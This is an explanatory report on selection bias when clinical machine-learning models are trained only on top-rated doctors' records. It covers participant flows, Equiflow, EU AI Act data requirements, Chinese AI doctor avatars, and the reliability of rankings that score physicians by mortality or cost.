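# Training clinical machine learning on top-rated doctors' records: selection bias and its effect on other patients

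## Why developers train on the best doctors' records, and what selection bias is

Clinical machine learning uses the records of past patients to train computer models that assist with the care of new ones. A model may estimate a patient's risk of dying in hospital or suggest a test, a diagnosis or a drug. The training data come from electronic health records, where hospitals keep test results, prescriptions, diagnoses and notes. These records reflect the judgement of the doctors who treated the patients, and doctors differ in skill and make mistakes. A developer can train on all the records, errors included, or only on those of top-rated doctors, who may be ranked by patient mortality, reputation among colleagues, seniority or patient reviews.

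Selecting records by doctor also selects which patients are in the training data. A famous specialist may see sicker or wealthier patients than a family doctor does, and may work with better equipment. A model trained only on those patients can make errors on others. Statisticians call this selection bias, which is error that arises because the patients in the training data differ systematically from the patients on whom doctors will use the model.

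### The case for filtering

A model trained on past decisions repeats past mistakes, and ordinary testing does not expose them. Zikos and DeLellis (2018) call this "historical decision bias" in *CDSS-RM*, a set of design principles for software that supports clinical decisions, and illustrate it with six invented records. Three patients have a cough and a diagnosis of flu, and three have dyspnea (shortness of breath) and a diagnosis of COPD, a chronic lung disease. One diagnosis in each group is wrong, but nothing in the data marks the error. A program trained on these records learns that cough means flu and dyspnea means COPD. These rules match all six recorded diagnoses but would match only four of the six true ones.

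Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, states the problem mathematically. Write π₀ for the policy of the clinicians who produced the data, meaning the probability that they give treatment T to a patient with characteristics X. Write U for the patient's utility, which is how good the result is for that patient, side effects included. Then there are two different goals:

- Imitation: choose the policy π that minimises KL(π, π₀), where KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one probability distribution lies from another.
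- Treatment: choose the policy π that maximises the expected value of U.

The imitation goal does not include U. Weisenthal imagines a medical community that prescribes statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs, based on cholesterol levels alone. A model that imitated this community perfectly would ignore whether patients later had heart attacks. Filtering keeps the same goal but replaces π₀ with the policy of better doctors, so the model copies better medicine if the ranking is sound.

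In *Lingdan-V2*, Hua, Wei and colleagues (2026) built language models that write herbal prescriptions in traditional Chinese medicine. In the last stage of training, the model earns a reward based on how closely its prescription matches the doctor's. For part of that stage, the team started with about 20,000 cases from more than 40 physicians, selected for quality, and kept only the cases of five physicians. They then generated variants of those cases, which gave them 9,849 training examples. Earlier stages used a far wider pool of medical records. Narrowing the pool can help even when nobody made a mistake, because two competent doctors may choose different herbs for the same patient, and a model that has to match both gets contradictory signals. Hua and colleagues found that differences between physicians affected the stability of the reward.

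A better-known attempt to train a system on the judgment of a select group is Watson for Oncology, IBM's adviser on cancer treatment. Its recommendations came from a couple of dozen physicians at one eminent hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, according to Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. Fortune (2018) relayed a report by the medical news site Stat that internal documents listed unsafe and incorrect recommendations, and that the doctors had trained the system on hypothetical cases instead of real patient data. IBM disputed the account, and no patients were harmed. Hypothetical cases are not filtered records, so the episode offers little evidence about the effects of filtering. At most, it is a reason not to trust a model just because distinguished doctors trained it.

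Developers can also filter records by the quality of each decision, regardless of which doctor made it. Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) did this in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, using inverse reinforcement learning, a technique that infers doctors' goals from their decisions. The technique assumes that the doctors chose nearly as well as they could, so poor decisions in the data lead it to infer the wrong goals. The team used intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, covering 4,488 patients with dangerously low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis. They inferred the doctors' goals from all the records, scored each course of treatment by how far it fell short of the best available action under those goals, dropped the worst-scoring half, and inferred the goals again from the rest.

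For low blood pressure, the estimated values of patients' conditions tended to rise when they changed; for sepsis, some rose and others fell. These values are the model's own estimates, so a rise is not a measured gain in health. The discarded courses of treatment showed no association with death in hospital. Doctors were also judged by consensus, so one who was right when most colleagues were wrong would have been placed in the discarded half.

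Zikos and DeLellis propose learning from patients' outcomes instead of doctors' choices, by recommending the therapy after which similar patients improved, whatever most doctors prescribed. But Bovenzi and colleagues point out that hospitals may not assign patients to clinicians at random, so outcomes alone cannot separate good decisions from bad ones. A doctor who takes the hardest cases will lose more patients than a colleague who takes easy ones, even if every decision was correct. Any ranking of doctors by mortality has the same problem.

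### Learning from the crowd

The opposite approach is to learn from all doctors. In *Extracting Physician Group Intelligence from Electronic Health Records*, Weber and Kohane (2013) measured how long physicians waited before repeating a laboratory test on the same patient. They reasoned that a doctor's decision to order a test reflects many things the doctor knows, and that the records of many doctors together hold a "group intelligence" worth extracting.

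OrderRex, an early order recommender from Stanford, turned the idea into a tool. As a hospital intern faced with rare diseases, its inventor, Jonathan Chen, wanted to read the chart of a similar patient treated by an experienced clinician, much as a developer might filter records by doctor. According to Stanford University's *Could OrderRex become the Amazon of EMRs?*, Chen then wondered why stop at one chart when the last thousand were available. The premise was that all practising doctors already make their best guess for their patients.

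The method resembles how online shops suggest products. Atlas of Science's *OrderRex* describes how Chen's team took a year of records from Stanford's hospital, covering more than 18,000 patients and 5.4 million items, and counted how often one event followed another, such as a chest X-ray within an hour of a heart tracing. The program then used the first four hours of each new patient's record to list the ten orders most likely to come next. On average, 38% of its suggestions matched what doctors ordered within 24 hours, compared with 33% for a list of the hospital's most common orders, a real but small gain. *ClinicNet*, a later project at the same hospital, trained neural networks for a similar task on the records of 57,624 patients.

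A model can match what doctors do and still be wrong, and the OrderRex team left open whether past practice represents "the wisdom of the crowd or the tyranny of the mob". The answer depends largely on how common the errors are. According to Atlas of Science, up to 25% of patients with a heart attack do not receive the aspirin they should. A model that recommends the most common decision would still recommend aspirin, because most patients receive it. But doctors' compliance with evidence-based guidelines ranges from 20% to 80%. Where it is 20%, most decisions depart from the guideline, and the model's recommendations would too, however many doctors' records it was trained on.

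Developers also can't always tell which doctors are better, because up to 90% of guideline recommendations lack high-quality evidence for or against them. A later Stanford study compared training on low-mortality doctors' records with training on all doctors' records.

Developers can also choose a middle course between training on all doctors' records and training on only the best doctors' records. Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, argues that discarding every imperfect example wastes most of the data, while treating all examples as equally good adds noise. Islam's methods keep the imperfect examples but give the better ones more weight. Adding weaker examples improved the learned policy when they were ranked but made it worse when they were not. This finding comes mainly from students using tutoring software, though Islam also ran tests on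 three clinical datasets.

### How developers train and test a clinical model

*Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO* (Golivand Darvishvand, Skinner and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the steps with the records of 78 children at one medical center in Dallas. ECMO (extracorporeal membrane oxygenation) is a machine that takes over the work of a failing heart or lungs. The researchers described each hour of treatment with 48 numbers, including blood pressure, oxygen levels and how these had changed since the previous hour. They then labeled each hour with whether the clinicians increased, decreased or did not change each of four quantities.

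Training means adjusting a model, or giving it worked examples, so that it predicts the label from the numbers. To test the model, the team left out one child, trained on the other 77, compared the predictions with what had happened to that child, and repeated this for every child. The labels are approximate because the records did not say when clinicians intervened. The team inferred an intervention whenever one of four quantities moved past a threshold, but three of these are blood measurements, which can also change without an intervention.

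This is an imitation model, which is trained to reproduce doctors' decisions, such as a diagnosis, test or prescription. An outcome model predicts what will happen to the patient, such as death or readmission, and may use the doctor's decision as one of its inputs. OrderRex used the same method for both, since a program that can estimate the probability of an aspirin order can also estimate the probability of death.

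The training population is the patients whose records were used to train the model, in this case children treated in Dallas. The target population is the patients on whom clinicians will use it, say children on ECMO anywhere in the United States. Testing the model on each Dallas child in turn, after training it on the others, shows how well it does on further Dallas children, but not how well it would do on children with congenital heart disease, whom the team excluded because they need specialised management.

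Case mix is the make-up of a group of patients by how sick they are, their age, their other illnesses and their circumstances. If one doctor's hundred pneumonia patients are mostly otherwise healthy forty-year-olds and another's are mostly eighty-year-olds with heart failure, the two groups' death rates will differ even if the doctors are equally skilled.

Two common measures of accuracy are AUROC and calibration. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. OrderRex reached 0.84 for death within 30 days, so if one patient who died and one who survived were picked at random, there was about an 84% chance that it had given the higher risk to the one who died. This does not mean that 84% of its predictions were correct. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the rates that occur. If a well-calibrated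 model gives a group of patients a 20% risk of death, about 20 in every 100 of them will die. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, halving every risk predicted by a well-calibrated model would leave its AUROC unchanged but make patients' risk of death appear half as high as it is.

### What the filter selects

Suppose S is 1 if the developer keeps a record and 0 if not, X is the patient information in the record, and Y is the outcome. *Sample Selection Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Chauhan, Clifton and colleagues, 2024) uses an indicator like S to distinguish kinds of selection by what the indicator depends on.

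Suppose a developer keeps every tenth record at random. S then depends on nothing, and the patients who remain resemble the rest. Suppose instead that the developer keeps only patients under 65. Now S depends on X, and the training population is younger than the target population. Among patients with the same X, though, the outcomes are still typical:

P(Y | X, S = 1) = P(Y | X)

Selection can leave a model with few or no records of some kinds of patients. When selection depends on the outcome, the records also give the wrong outcome rate for the patients they do include. Suppose 1,000 patients look identical on paper and 100 of them die. If we keep the records of 90% of the survivors but only half of those who died, we have 810 survivors and 50 deaths. The death rate in these records is 5.8%, while the true rate is 10%. Adding more records selected in the same way would not correct the error.

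A filter by doctor selects records by the name on the chart, without using X or Y directly. S can still depend on the patient, because referrals and hospital rules send particular patients to particular doctors. If the ranking uses mortality, S also depends on the outcome, because each death lowers the chance that the doctor's records are kept. A ranking by seniority avoids that direct link, though senior doctors' patients may still be sicker or healthier in ways that the records don't capture.

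In experiments on synthetic and partly synthetic data, Chauhan and colleagues found that selection could make models perform much worse on the target population than on the patients in a study. They focused mainly on patients whose outcomes are missing, for instance because they dropped out. A developer who filters by doctor is often in a better position, because the discarded records still exist, include outcomes, and can be used to test the model.

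The filter therefore does two things at once, and it helps to write them apart. With T again for the treatment, the pattern in any set of records is a product of three parts:

P(X, T, Y) = P(X) × P(T | X) × P(Y | X, T)

Medical records reflect three things: who the patients are, what doctors do for them, and what happens to patients who receive that treatment. Developers keep only top-rated doctors' records to improve the second, the quality of the decisions, but this changes the first too. If they keep only the records of a hospital's leading cardiologists, the prescriptions for heart failure may well get better. But the data will no longer include the frail 85-year-old with failing kidneys who never travels to the specialist clinic, or what her family doctor had learned about dosing her drugs. The third can also change, if top-rated surgeons perform the same operation more skilfully than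 others do.

So the case for filtering is really a case about imitation models. An outcome model has much less to gain, because a death is recorded just as truly in a poor doctor's chart as in a good one's, and it bears the same risk from a skewed set of patients. (Outcomes that are themselves judgements, such as a later diagnosis, are an exception.)

The rest of this report follows the steps of building or judging such a model, in order: stating which patients the model is for, testing whether the ranking of doctors measures skill, working out what filtering by that ranking distorts, deciding whether to filter, checking accuracy on the patients left out, and correcting what can be corrected.

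## Stating which patients the model is for and recording who was left out

Before opening any records, a developer should define the target population in enough detail that a stranger could tell whether a given patient belongs to it. "Patients with insomnia" is too vague. "Adults anywhere in China who ask a phone app about poor sleep, most of whom have never seen a sleep specialist" is much better, because it specifies who the patients are, where they seek help and how far they have got in the health system. The developer should then list every step a patient's record must pass to reach the training set, and how many patients each step removes.

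### How a record reaches the training set

Selecting records by doctor is only one of the steps that determine whether a patient's record enters the training data. The patient must first reach a clinic, get a referral and see a doctor who ranks high enough. The record must then include the outcome and be complete enough to use.

Because a record has to pass every step, the losses compound. Suppose half the target population lives in cities and half in the countryside, and each of these six steps keeps 90% of the city patients and 70% of the rural ones. Then 53% of the city patients remain (0.9⁶), but only 12% of the rural ones (0.7⁶). Rural patients now make up 18% of the training population instead of 50%, although no single step removed more than 30% of them.

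People who never reach a clinic leave no record there. In *医生有了AI分身，看病会不一样吗* (姚, 2026), a newspaper article on AI versions of doctors, the surgeon Fan Haining describes herders who ride a motorbike for more than ten hours in winter to see a doctor. Fan heads a university hospital in the highland province of Qinghai. Its records cover the herders who made the journey but not those who stayed at home, who probably had milder complaints or less money.

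When patients reach a doctor by referral or after failed treatment elsewhere, that doctor's records leave out people whose first doctor solved the problem. *What's Standing in the Way of China's Medical AI Agents?* (Cui and Xu, 2026) reports that Mao Hongjing, a sleep specialist in Hangzhou, sees patients who have already tried a series of unsuitable sleep drugs. Often nobody has properly investigated the depression, anxiety or sleep apnea behind their insomnia. Someone who slept badly for two weeks before an exam and then recovered is unlikely to appear in Mao's records.

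The choice of doctor favours patients who can travel, wait and pay. China's leading hospitals and specialists cluster in the richer eastern provinces, and appointments with Mao were hard to get even there. Selecting by rating excludes every patient of doctors below the cut-off. Districts with no top-rated doctor are missing from the data, and patients of doctors too new to have a rating may be missing too.

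Developers also often drop patients whose records have gaps. These gaps are rarely random, as Ellen, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) explain in *Equiflow*. Poorer patients are more likely to use several hospitals and clinics, so each one holds only part of their history, and groups who face barriers to care get fewer tests. In *AI医生“转正”还有多少关要闯* (代, 2025), Li Jianxing, who heads urology at a Beijing hospital, described primary-care records as less standardised and often missing useful information. A rule that keeps only complete records would therefore tend to remove primary-care patients first.

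The rule could also exclude most hospital data. Zhu Tongyu, a medical school vice dean in Shanghai, estimated that about 30% of it is high quality. Even a complete record can be misleading. Zhu told Cui and Xu that a doctor may record a higher daily dose than the patient needs so that the patient gets enough pills despite insurance limits.

The last step removes patients whose outcome nobody recorded, such as those who moved away or changed hospital. Developers can still train an imitation model on these patients, but they cannot train an outcome model on them or check whether the doctor's decision helped them.

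### AI versions of famous doctors

The largest current example of AI built on renowned doctors is in China. Ant Group, the company behind the payment app Alipay, offers AI versions of individual specialists that the public can question by text or voice at any hour. There were nearly 100 in spring 2025 (Shen, *Ant Group ramps up healthcare presence as ‘AI doctors’ gain popularity*), more than 300 by September 2025 (Debbarma, 2025, *Ant Group’s AQ health app expands inclusive and accessible care in China*), and more than 500 by December (Qian, 2025, *Ant Afu Has Become China's Top AI Health Management App*). By November 2026, more than 2,000 doctors in about 28 specialties had an AI version (姚).

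The public accounts do not establish whether each AI version learned from its doctor's patient records. Shen reports that the AI doctors run on Ant's own medical model and that each doctor's team trains its version, but this does not show whether the team supplied records, written advice or corrected answers.

The fullest account comes from 迟 and 潘, two urologists at Renji Hospital in Shanghai, whose department built a urology adviser with Alipay. The team collected more than 500,000 items of patient treatment data and turned a selection of them into over 180,000 examples of reasoning that the team had defined or rewritten as correct. They also used guidelines and textbooks, and doctors compiled a library of standard cases that covers 97.6% of the range of urological disease. Such a library can include nearly every disease and still contain little about how each one looks in a village clinic,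 where patients come earlier and with less clear symptoms.

At Tsinghua University's Zijing AI Hospital, a team trains AI doctors first on simulated patients. The AI doctors then work alongside real doctors and gradually adopt their way of questioning patients and writing notes. Nearly 200 doctors have built their own versions, and nine hospitals have tested the system. The developers measure success partly by how often doctors accept or edit the output.

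So none of these systems is a clear example of training on filtered records. It still matters which patients the specialists saw, because a specialist's experience comes from the same people as the specialist's records. If Mao's team writes down how to respond to a person who cannot sleep, the advice will reflect the patients who reach Mao's clinic, whether or not the model uses their charts.

Those patients are a small fraction of the people who now receive the advice. Mao used to see at most 10,000 patients a year, while the AI version served 3.68 million people in one year. Even if all of a year's clinic patients had also used the app, they would have made up less than 0.3% of its users. Over nearly 30 years of practice, Mao would have seen at most 300,000 patients, equal to about 8% of the app's users in that one year.

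People other than the patient may also use a doctor's AI version. The AI version of Duan Tao, an obstetrician in Shanghai, had handled 160,000 consultations by December 2025, and 24% of its users were men. Duan explained that men cannot accompany their wives to prenatal check-ups in person and that the app lets them take part. In many of these conversations, the person typing is presumably not the patient. A husband describing his wife's bleeding may leave out things she would have mentioned, and no examination follows that could reveal them. A statement of the target population for such a tool should name both the patients and the people who will describe their symptoms.

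Geography differs too. According to Ant, 60% of the app's users were in third-tier or smaller cities in September 2025, as were about 55% of its monthly users in December. (Chinese cities are informally ranked in tiers, with Beijing and Shanghai in the first.) These figures cover the whole app, so the share for any one doctor's AI version may be higher or lower, but they suggest that a large part of the audience lives far from the leading hospitals where the doctors work.

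The operators reply that these services provide health information and do not diagnose or treat anyone. Chinese rules also forbid AI from generating prescriptions automatically, and a human doctor makes the final decision. For a herder in Qinghai, the alternative to an imperfect answer may be a day's travel by motorbike or no answer at all. Duan estimated that about 70% of patients' questions are basic and often repetitive ones about pregnancy, on which a Shanghai specialist and a village doctor would probably agree.

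In practice, though, information is hard to separate from medical advice. Cui and Xu describe Mao's AI version as taking a medical history, recommending personalised treatment plans and providing follow-up behavioural therapy. General information can also do harm if it persuades someone to stay at home. 代 describes a parent who asked an unnamed AI tool about a child's repeated cough and fever. The tool attributed the symptoms to an ordinary respiratory infection, the parent treated the child at home, and a hospital later diagnosed viral pneumonia. Whether a cough needs a doctor depends on how common serious illness is among the people asking, and that is hard to learn from a specialist's clinic. If a service is meant only for everyday questions from the public, its developer has even more reason to test it on members of the public.

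### Accuracy in primary care

According to 代, a children's model in Beijing combines the clinical experience of more than 300 well-known paediatric specialists with a large number of anonymised medical records, and covers more than 3,000 childhood diseases. The article does not specify how the developers captured the specialists' experience or whose patients the records describe.

In the summer of 2025, a child came to a small-town hospital in Fangshan, on the outskirts of Beijing, with persistent swelling on one side of the face. The doctor suspected a dental problem, but a dental examination found nothing. After several rounds of questions, the model suggested parotitis, an inflammation of the salivary gland in front of the ear, which led to the right diagnosis. The case shows that specialists' knowledge can help general doctors, but a single success does not show how often the model misleads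 them.

The evidence for Ant's urology adviser comes closer to a real measurement. Debbarma reports that the adviser raised community doctors' accuracy by 4 to 8% in a study in which 150 doctors diagnosed 1,000 patients. The result is encouraging, and community doctors are the kind of user who matters. But Debbarma doesn't give the doctors' accuracy without the adviser or say where the patients came from. If they came from Renji's own wards, the study tested community doctors on a leading hospital's mix of patients.

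Other figures are weaker evidence. Mao's AI version began at about 20% of Mao's proficiency, and by April 2026 its diagnoses reportedly matched Mao's 78% of the time. The 78% figure measures agreement with one expert, and Cui and Xu do not describe the patients. Another company's device, on trial in 20 community health centres in Beijing, produced a "reasonable" list of possible diagnoses 96% of the time. However, 代 does not explain who judged the lists or how, and nothing links the device to top-rated doctors.

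Ruisi, a Chinese program that screens for Alzheimer's disease, is only 50 to 60% accurate. Its developers are now collecting 4,000 cases from the community, where people would use it, and checking the results against brain scans. Such tests are needed because, as Li Jianxing warns, a model trained on one hospital's data may adapt badly to primary care.

### Drawing a participant flow

A participant flow is a diagram that starts with everyone who could have entered a dataset and shows how many people each exclusion removed. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) has a good example. They studied K Health's software at a virtual clinic run with Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital. Patients type their symptoms into an app, the software suggests diagnoses, tests and drugs, and a physician then sees the patient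 by video.

K Health had trained the software on records from a large American telehealth clinic and added rules based on guidelines. Nobody filtered those records by the doctor's rank. The study is useful here because excluding patients from testing narrows a claim in the same way as excluding them from training data.

| Visits left | Removed | Reason | Patients the result no longer covers |
|---|---|---|---|
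| 1,023 | – | All visits by adults with acute symptoms, 12 June to 14 July 2024 | People who did not use the app |
| 733 | 290 | Symptoms outside five chosen groups | Those with, for example, back pain or a rash |
| 639 | 94 | Incomplete records | Those whose questionnaire or video failed |
| 506 | 133 | Software withheld its advice | Those whose need for emergency care was unclear |
| 461 | 45 | Clinician was not a physician | Those who saw other clinical staff |

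Doctors who reviewed the remaining 461 visits rated the software's recommendations as optimal in 77.1% of them, compared with 67.1% for the treating physicians. Those visits were only 45% of the original 1,023, so the result doesn't show that the software outperforms doctors across urgent care. The team had chosen the five symptom groups (respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye and dental) because earlier work had found the software accurate on them.

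The 133 visits without advice matter even more. When the software estimates that a patient's chance of needing emergency care is in a middle range, it gives no advice beyond suggesting that the physician consider the emergency department. A second opinion might help these patients most. Withholding advice in these cases is sensible, but it means that the 77.1% describes only visits where the software was confident. Zeltzer and colleagues have no rating of the software's advice for the other 562 visits.

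The flow lets a reader quickly see which patients the result leaves out, but it doesn't show every weakness. The reviewers knew which recommendations came from the software, several reviewers worked for K Health, which paid for the study, and nobody followed the patients to see whether they recovered.

For filtered records, the diagram needs extra boxes. It should begin with the target population, even if the only available number is a rough estimate from a census or an insurer, and then show the losses at access, referral and choice of doctor. A separate box should show the number of doctors and patients before and after the ranking. Readers who saw only the number of filtered examples behind Hua and colleagues' herbal-prescription model, for instance, could not tell that the examples reflect five physicians' habits.

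### Equiflow: recording how the patients change

Counts alone can hide a great deal. If an exclusion removes 10% of patients, a conventional flow diagram looks the same whether it removed a random tenth or every patient over 80. Equiflow, the free software that Ellen and colleagues built, adds this information. The researcher loads the full dataset, names the characteristics to track, such as age, sex or severity of illness, and applies the exclusions in order. At each step the program draws the make-up of the remaining group and calculates how far it has moved. For a characteristic such as age, the measure is the standardised mean difference:

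SMD = (mean before − mean after) / √[(variance before + variance after) / 2]

This expresses the change in standard deviations, so a shift in age can be compared with a shift in blood pressure. Ellen and colleagues suggest that a change of more than 0.1 in either direction may be meaningful, though they warn that the right threshold depends on the question.

Their main example uses records from intensive care units at more than 200 American hospitals. An imaginary team wants to know whether a raised level of troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, predicts death in patients with sepsis. The team starts with 126,750 patients. Removing those with known heart disease leaves 117,489, restricting the data to sepsis leaves 17,161, and keeping only patients with a troponin result leaves 1,094.

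A study of troponin has to leave out patients whose troponin was never measured, but that last step changed the makeup of the sample. The average age rose from 64.6 to 69.1 (an SMD of 0.3), average severity rose by about as much, and the share of white patients rose from 78.0% to 85.3%. Doctors decide whom to test, and they test some groups more than others. In a study of 37 million emergency visits that Ellen and colleagues cite, Hispanic patients had about 8% lower odds of a troponin test than white patients.

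A single summary number can understate how much a small group has shrunk. The standardized mean difference (SMD) for race and ethnicity at the last step was 0.2, which is conventionally considered small. But in that step the share of Hispanic patients fell from 3.9% to 1.0%, leaving 11 people. No model could learn much about Hispanic patients from 11 records, so developers should check the counts for each group as well as the SMD.

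In a second example, using intensive care records from another database, the imaginary team excluded about 4,000 of 65,366 patients because they had no creatinine result (a blood test of kidney function) or stayed less than 12 hours. Every SMD was 0.03 or lower, far below the suggested threshold. But the number of intensive care deaths in the data fell from 4,881 to 4,138, so nearly one in five of the excluded patients had died, compared with 7.5% of the whole group. An outcome model trained on the remaining patients would have too few examples of patients who die quickly.

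Equiflow can also track exclusions unrelated to missing tests. A developer can add a step that keeps only patients treated by a top-rated doctor and see whether those who remain are younger, richer or less ill. Equiflow does not correct these differences, and it tracks only what the records contain, so it misses a herder who never reached the hospital. Comparing the final group with the target population therefore requires outside data and a separate statistical test.

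### What reporting guidelines and EU law require

Two guidelines are relevant to how developers should describe their patients. TRIPOD, which has a newer version for machine learning called TRIPOD+AI, is a checklist for authors who publish prediction models. It stresses clear reporting of participant flow and data handling, according to Ellen and colleagues. PROBAST+AI gives people who judge such models a series of questions about bias and applicability, including some about fairness and whether the data are representative. Equiflow adds a way to show how the mix of patients changes at each exclusion, which neither guideline supplies.

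The European Union's AI Act requires by law that systems it classes as high-risk use representative data. The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. Training, validation and testing data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors". They must have suitable statistical properties for the people the system will be used on, and must take account of the geographical and functional setting. Developers must also identify gaps in the data and how to address them.

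A developer could argue that dropping weaker doctors' records removes errors, at least for an imitation model. But it can also make the data less representative, and the law requires both few errors and representative data. Article 10 offers a partial solution because a combination of data sets may meet the standard even if no single one does. A developer might therefore supplement top-rated doctors' records with others that cover the missing patients.

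Checking for missing groups may require sensitive information such as ethnicity. The amended Act lets developers of high-risk systems use this information to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and with safeguards (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

The EU AI Act's high-risk class includes any AI medical device that needs an outside body's approval under EU device law, as the vast majority do, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. The rules apply to these devices from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026. They apply to the high-risk uses listed separately in the Act's Annex III from 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that Annex III systems already on the market by then need to comply only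 if their makers substantially modify them later, with a 2030 deadline for systems intended for public authorities.

These duties may become lighter for medical devices. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing device law already protects patients at least as well as the Act does, and it may limit the Act's requirements in those areas, including Article 10. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, a separate proposal would go further by moving medical devices to another part of the Act, so that the high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly. The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament planned to vote on the revision of the device rules in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

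## Checking whether the ranking of doctors measures skill

Once a developer knows which patients the model is for, the next step is to check what the ranking of doctors measures. A doctor may rank highly because of skill, but also because of easier patients, a better-equipped hospital or luck. If skill has only a small effect on the ranking, keeping only the top-rated doctors' records discards most of the data, and the care in the remaining records is little better than in the rest.

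### What each ranking measures

| Ranking | What it counts | What else can raise a doctor's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Observed against expected mortality | Deaths among the doctor's patients, compared with the number a statistical model predicts | Patients who are healthier than their records suggest |
| Process score | The share of eligible patients who received recommended care, such as glaucoma screening | Patients who keep appointments and follow advice |
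| Cost score | Spending on the doctor's patients, compared with colleagues' similar patients | A rule that charges shared bills to another doctor |
| Seniority or reputation | Years in practice, place of training, colleagues' opinions | A famous medical school |
| Patient reviews | How satisfied the reviewers were | A handful of happy reviewers |

The ranking should measure what the model will copy. A process score checks decisions directly, so it suits an imitation model better than most rankings do. A surgeon's low death rate may come from manual skill, which a prescription recommender cannot learn from charts. Cost scores are the poorest guide to good medicine, since cheap care can be bad care, but statisticians have studied their errors closely, and the same errors affect the other scores.

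Scoring doctors requires a rule for deciding which patients belong to each doctor. In *Is Physician Cost Profiling Ready for Prime Time?*, Mehrotra, Adams and colleagues (2010) tested twelve such rules on Massachusetts insurance claims covering 1.1 million adults and more than 13,700 physicians. The usual rule assigns a whole episode of care to the physician who generated the largest share of its cost. Switching to one of the other rules moved between 17% and 61% of physicians into a different cost category. A developer who filters training data by doctor must choose a rule twice, first to score the doctors and then to decide which charts belong to the top-rated ones.

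### Risk adjustment and what it misses

Analysts adjust death rates for risk because some doctors take harder cases. They fit an outcome model to all the records, use it to estimate each patient's chance of dying, and add up the estimates for each doctor to get that doctor's expected number of deaths. Suppose two surgeons each operate on 100 patients. The first has 6 deaths against an expected 8, a ratio of 0.75. The second has 3 deaths against an expected 2, a ratio of 1.5. The second surgeon has the lower raw death rate but ranks worse after adjustment. The Stanford study of low-mortality doctors' records ranked its 1,822 clinicians this way.

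Analysts can adjust only for what the records contain. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, point out that a database may list diabetes and heart failure accurately but not their severity. Suppose two equally skilled doctors each treat 100 patients whose charts imply a 10% risk of death. The first doctor gets the most worrying cases from colleagues, and these patients' true risk is 15%. The second sees milder cases, whose true risk is 7%. The first doctor will have about 15 deaths against an expected 10, and the second about 7. A filter based on this ranking would keep the second doctor's charts, and an outcome model trained on them would underestimate the risk for patients with similar charts.

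Doyle, Ewer and Wagner (2010), in *Returns to Physician Human Capital*, warn that the best physicians can have the highest patient death rates because of referral bias, in which sicker patients are sent to better doctors. More detailed records help by narrowing the gap between what the doctor knew and what the analyst can see, but they rarely close it.

### How much of a ranking is luck

Chance would still separate doctors even if risk adjustment were perfect. Two equally good doctors with identical patients will seldom have exactly the same number of deaths. Reliability measures how much of the difference in scores is real. *The Reliability of Provider Profiling* (2009), a tutorial that John Adams wrote for the research institute RAND, defines it as:

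reliability = variance between doctors / (variance between doctors + sampling variance)

The variance between doctors measures how much their true rates differ. The sampling variance is the variation in a doctor's measured rate due to chance, and for a death rate p measured on n patients it equals p(1 − p)/n. A reliability of 0 means the scores differ only by chance, and 1 means every difference is real.

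Suppose the average death rate is 5% and the doctors' true rates have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, so most doctors lie between 4% and 6%. The variance between doctors is then 0.01², or 0.0001. If each doctor has 100 patients, the sampling variance is 0.05 × 0.95 / 100, or 0.000475, and

reliability = 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.000475) ≈ 0.17

About five-sixths of the variation in the ranking is noise. With 1,000 patients per doctor, the sampling variance falls to a tenth of its previous value and reliability rises to 0.68. But a busy hospital doctor might need years to collect 1,000 comparable patients, and by then both the doctor and medical practice may have changed.

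The tutorial shows how often doctors are mislabelled at different levels of reliability when the top-scoring quarter are labelled the best. At a reliability of 0.15, close to the example with 100 patients, 57% of the doctors who truly belong in the top quarter miss the label. Other doctors take their places, so more than half of those labelled the best do not belong in the top quarter. The share who miss the label is still 29% at a reliability of 0.70, which analysts often treat as acceptable, and 16% at 0.90.

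A developer can reduce the number of doctors wrongly included by requiring statistical evidence that each doctor is better than average, instead of selecting a fixed share of doctors. At a reliability of 0.70, such a test selects fewer than 1% of the doctors just below the middle, but it also misses about half of the true top quarter, which makes the training set smaller.

Adams, Mehrotra and Thomas (2010), in *Physician Cost Profiling*, found that 59% of the Massachusetts physicians they studied had cost scores with reliability below 0.70. Median reliability was 0.79 for gastroenterologists but only 0.05 for vascular surgeons, whose ranking was almost entirely noise. They estimated that labelling the lowest-cost quarter of physicians "lower cost" would misclassify 22% of all physicians.

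That 22% understates the problem for filtered records because it includes the many doctors whom the scheme correctly left off the list, while a developer trains only on records from doctors who made it. Mehrotra and colleagues estimated that, among doctors labelled lower cost, 39% in family practice, 50% in internal medicine and 67% in cardiovascular surgery did not deserve the label.

Requiring a minimum number of cases is a common but weak safeguard. In the Massachusetts data, two physicians each had more than 250 episodes of care, but one's reliability was almost 0.95 and the other's was low. Reliability also depends on how much the doctors differ. If nearly every doctor gives a recommended test to 95% of eligible patients, even thousands of patients per doctor may not be enough to tell who is better.

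Quality scores can also misclassify doctors. *Misclassification Risk of Tier-Based Physician Quality Performance Systems* (Adams and Paddock, 2016) examined scores for colorectal cancer, glaucoma and diabetes care among 23,085 physicians in Florida and New York. Some scores with a median reliability above 0.90 still misclassified more than 10% of physicians, according to Healthcare Economist's *Can we accurately classify physicians as high vs low quality* (2016).

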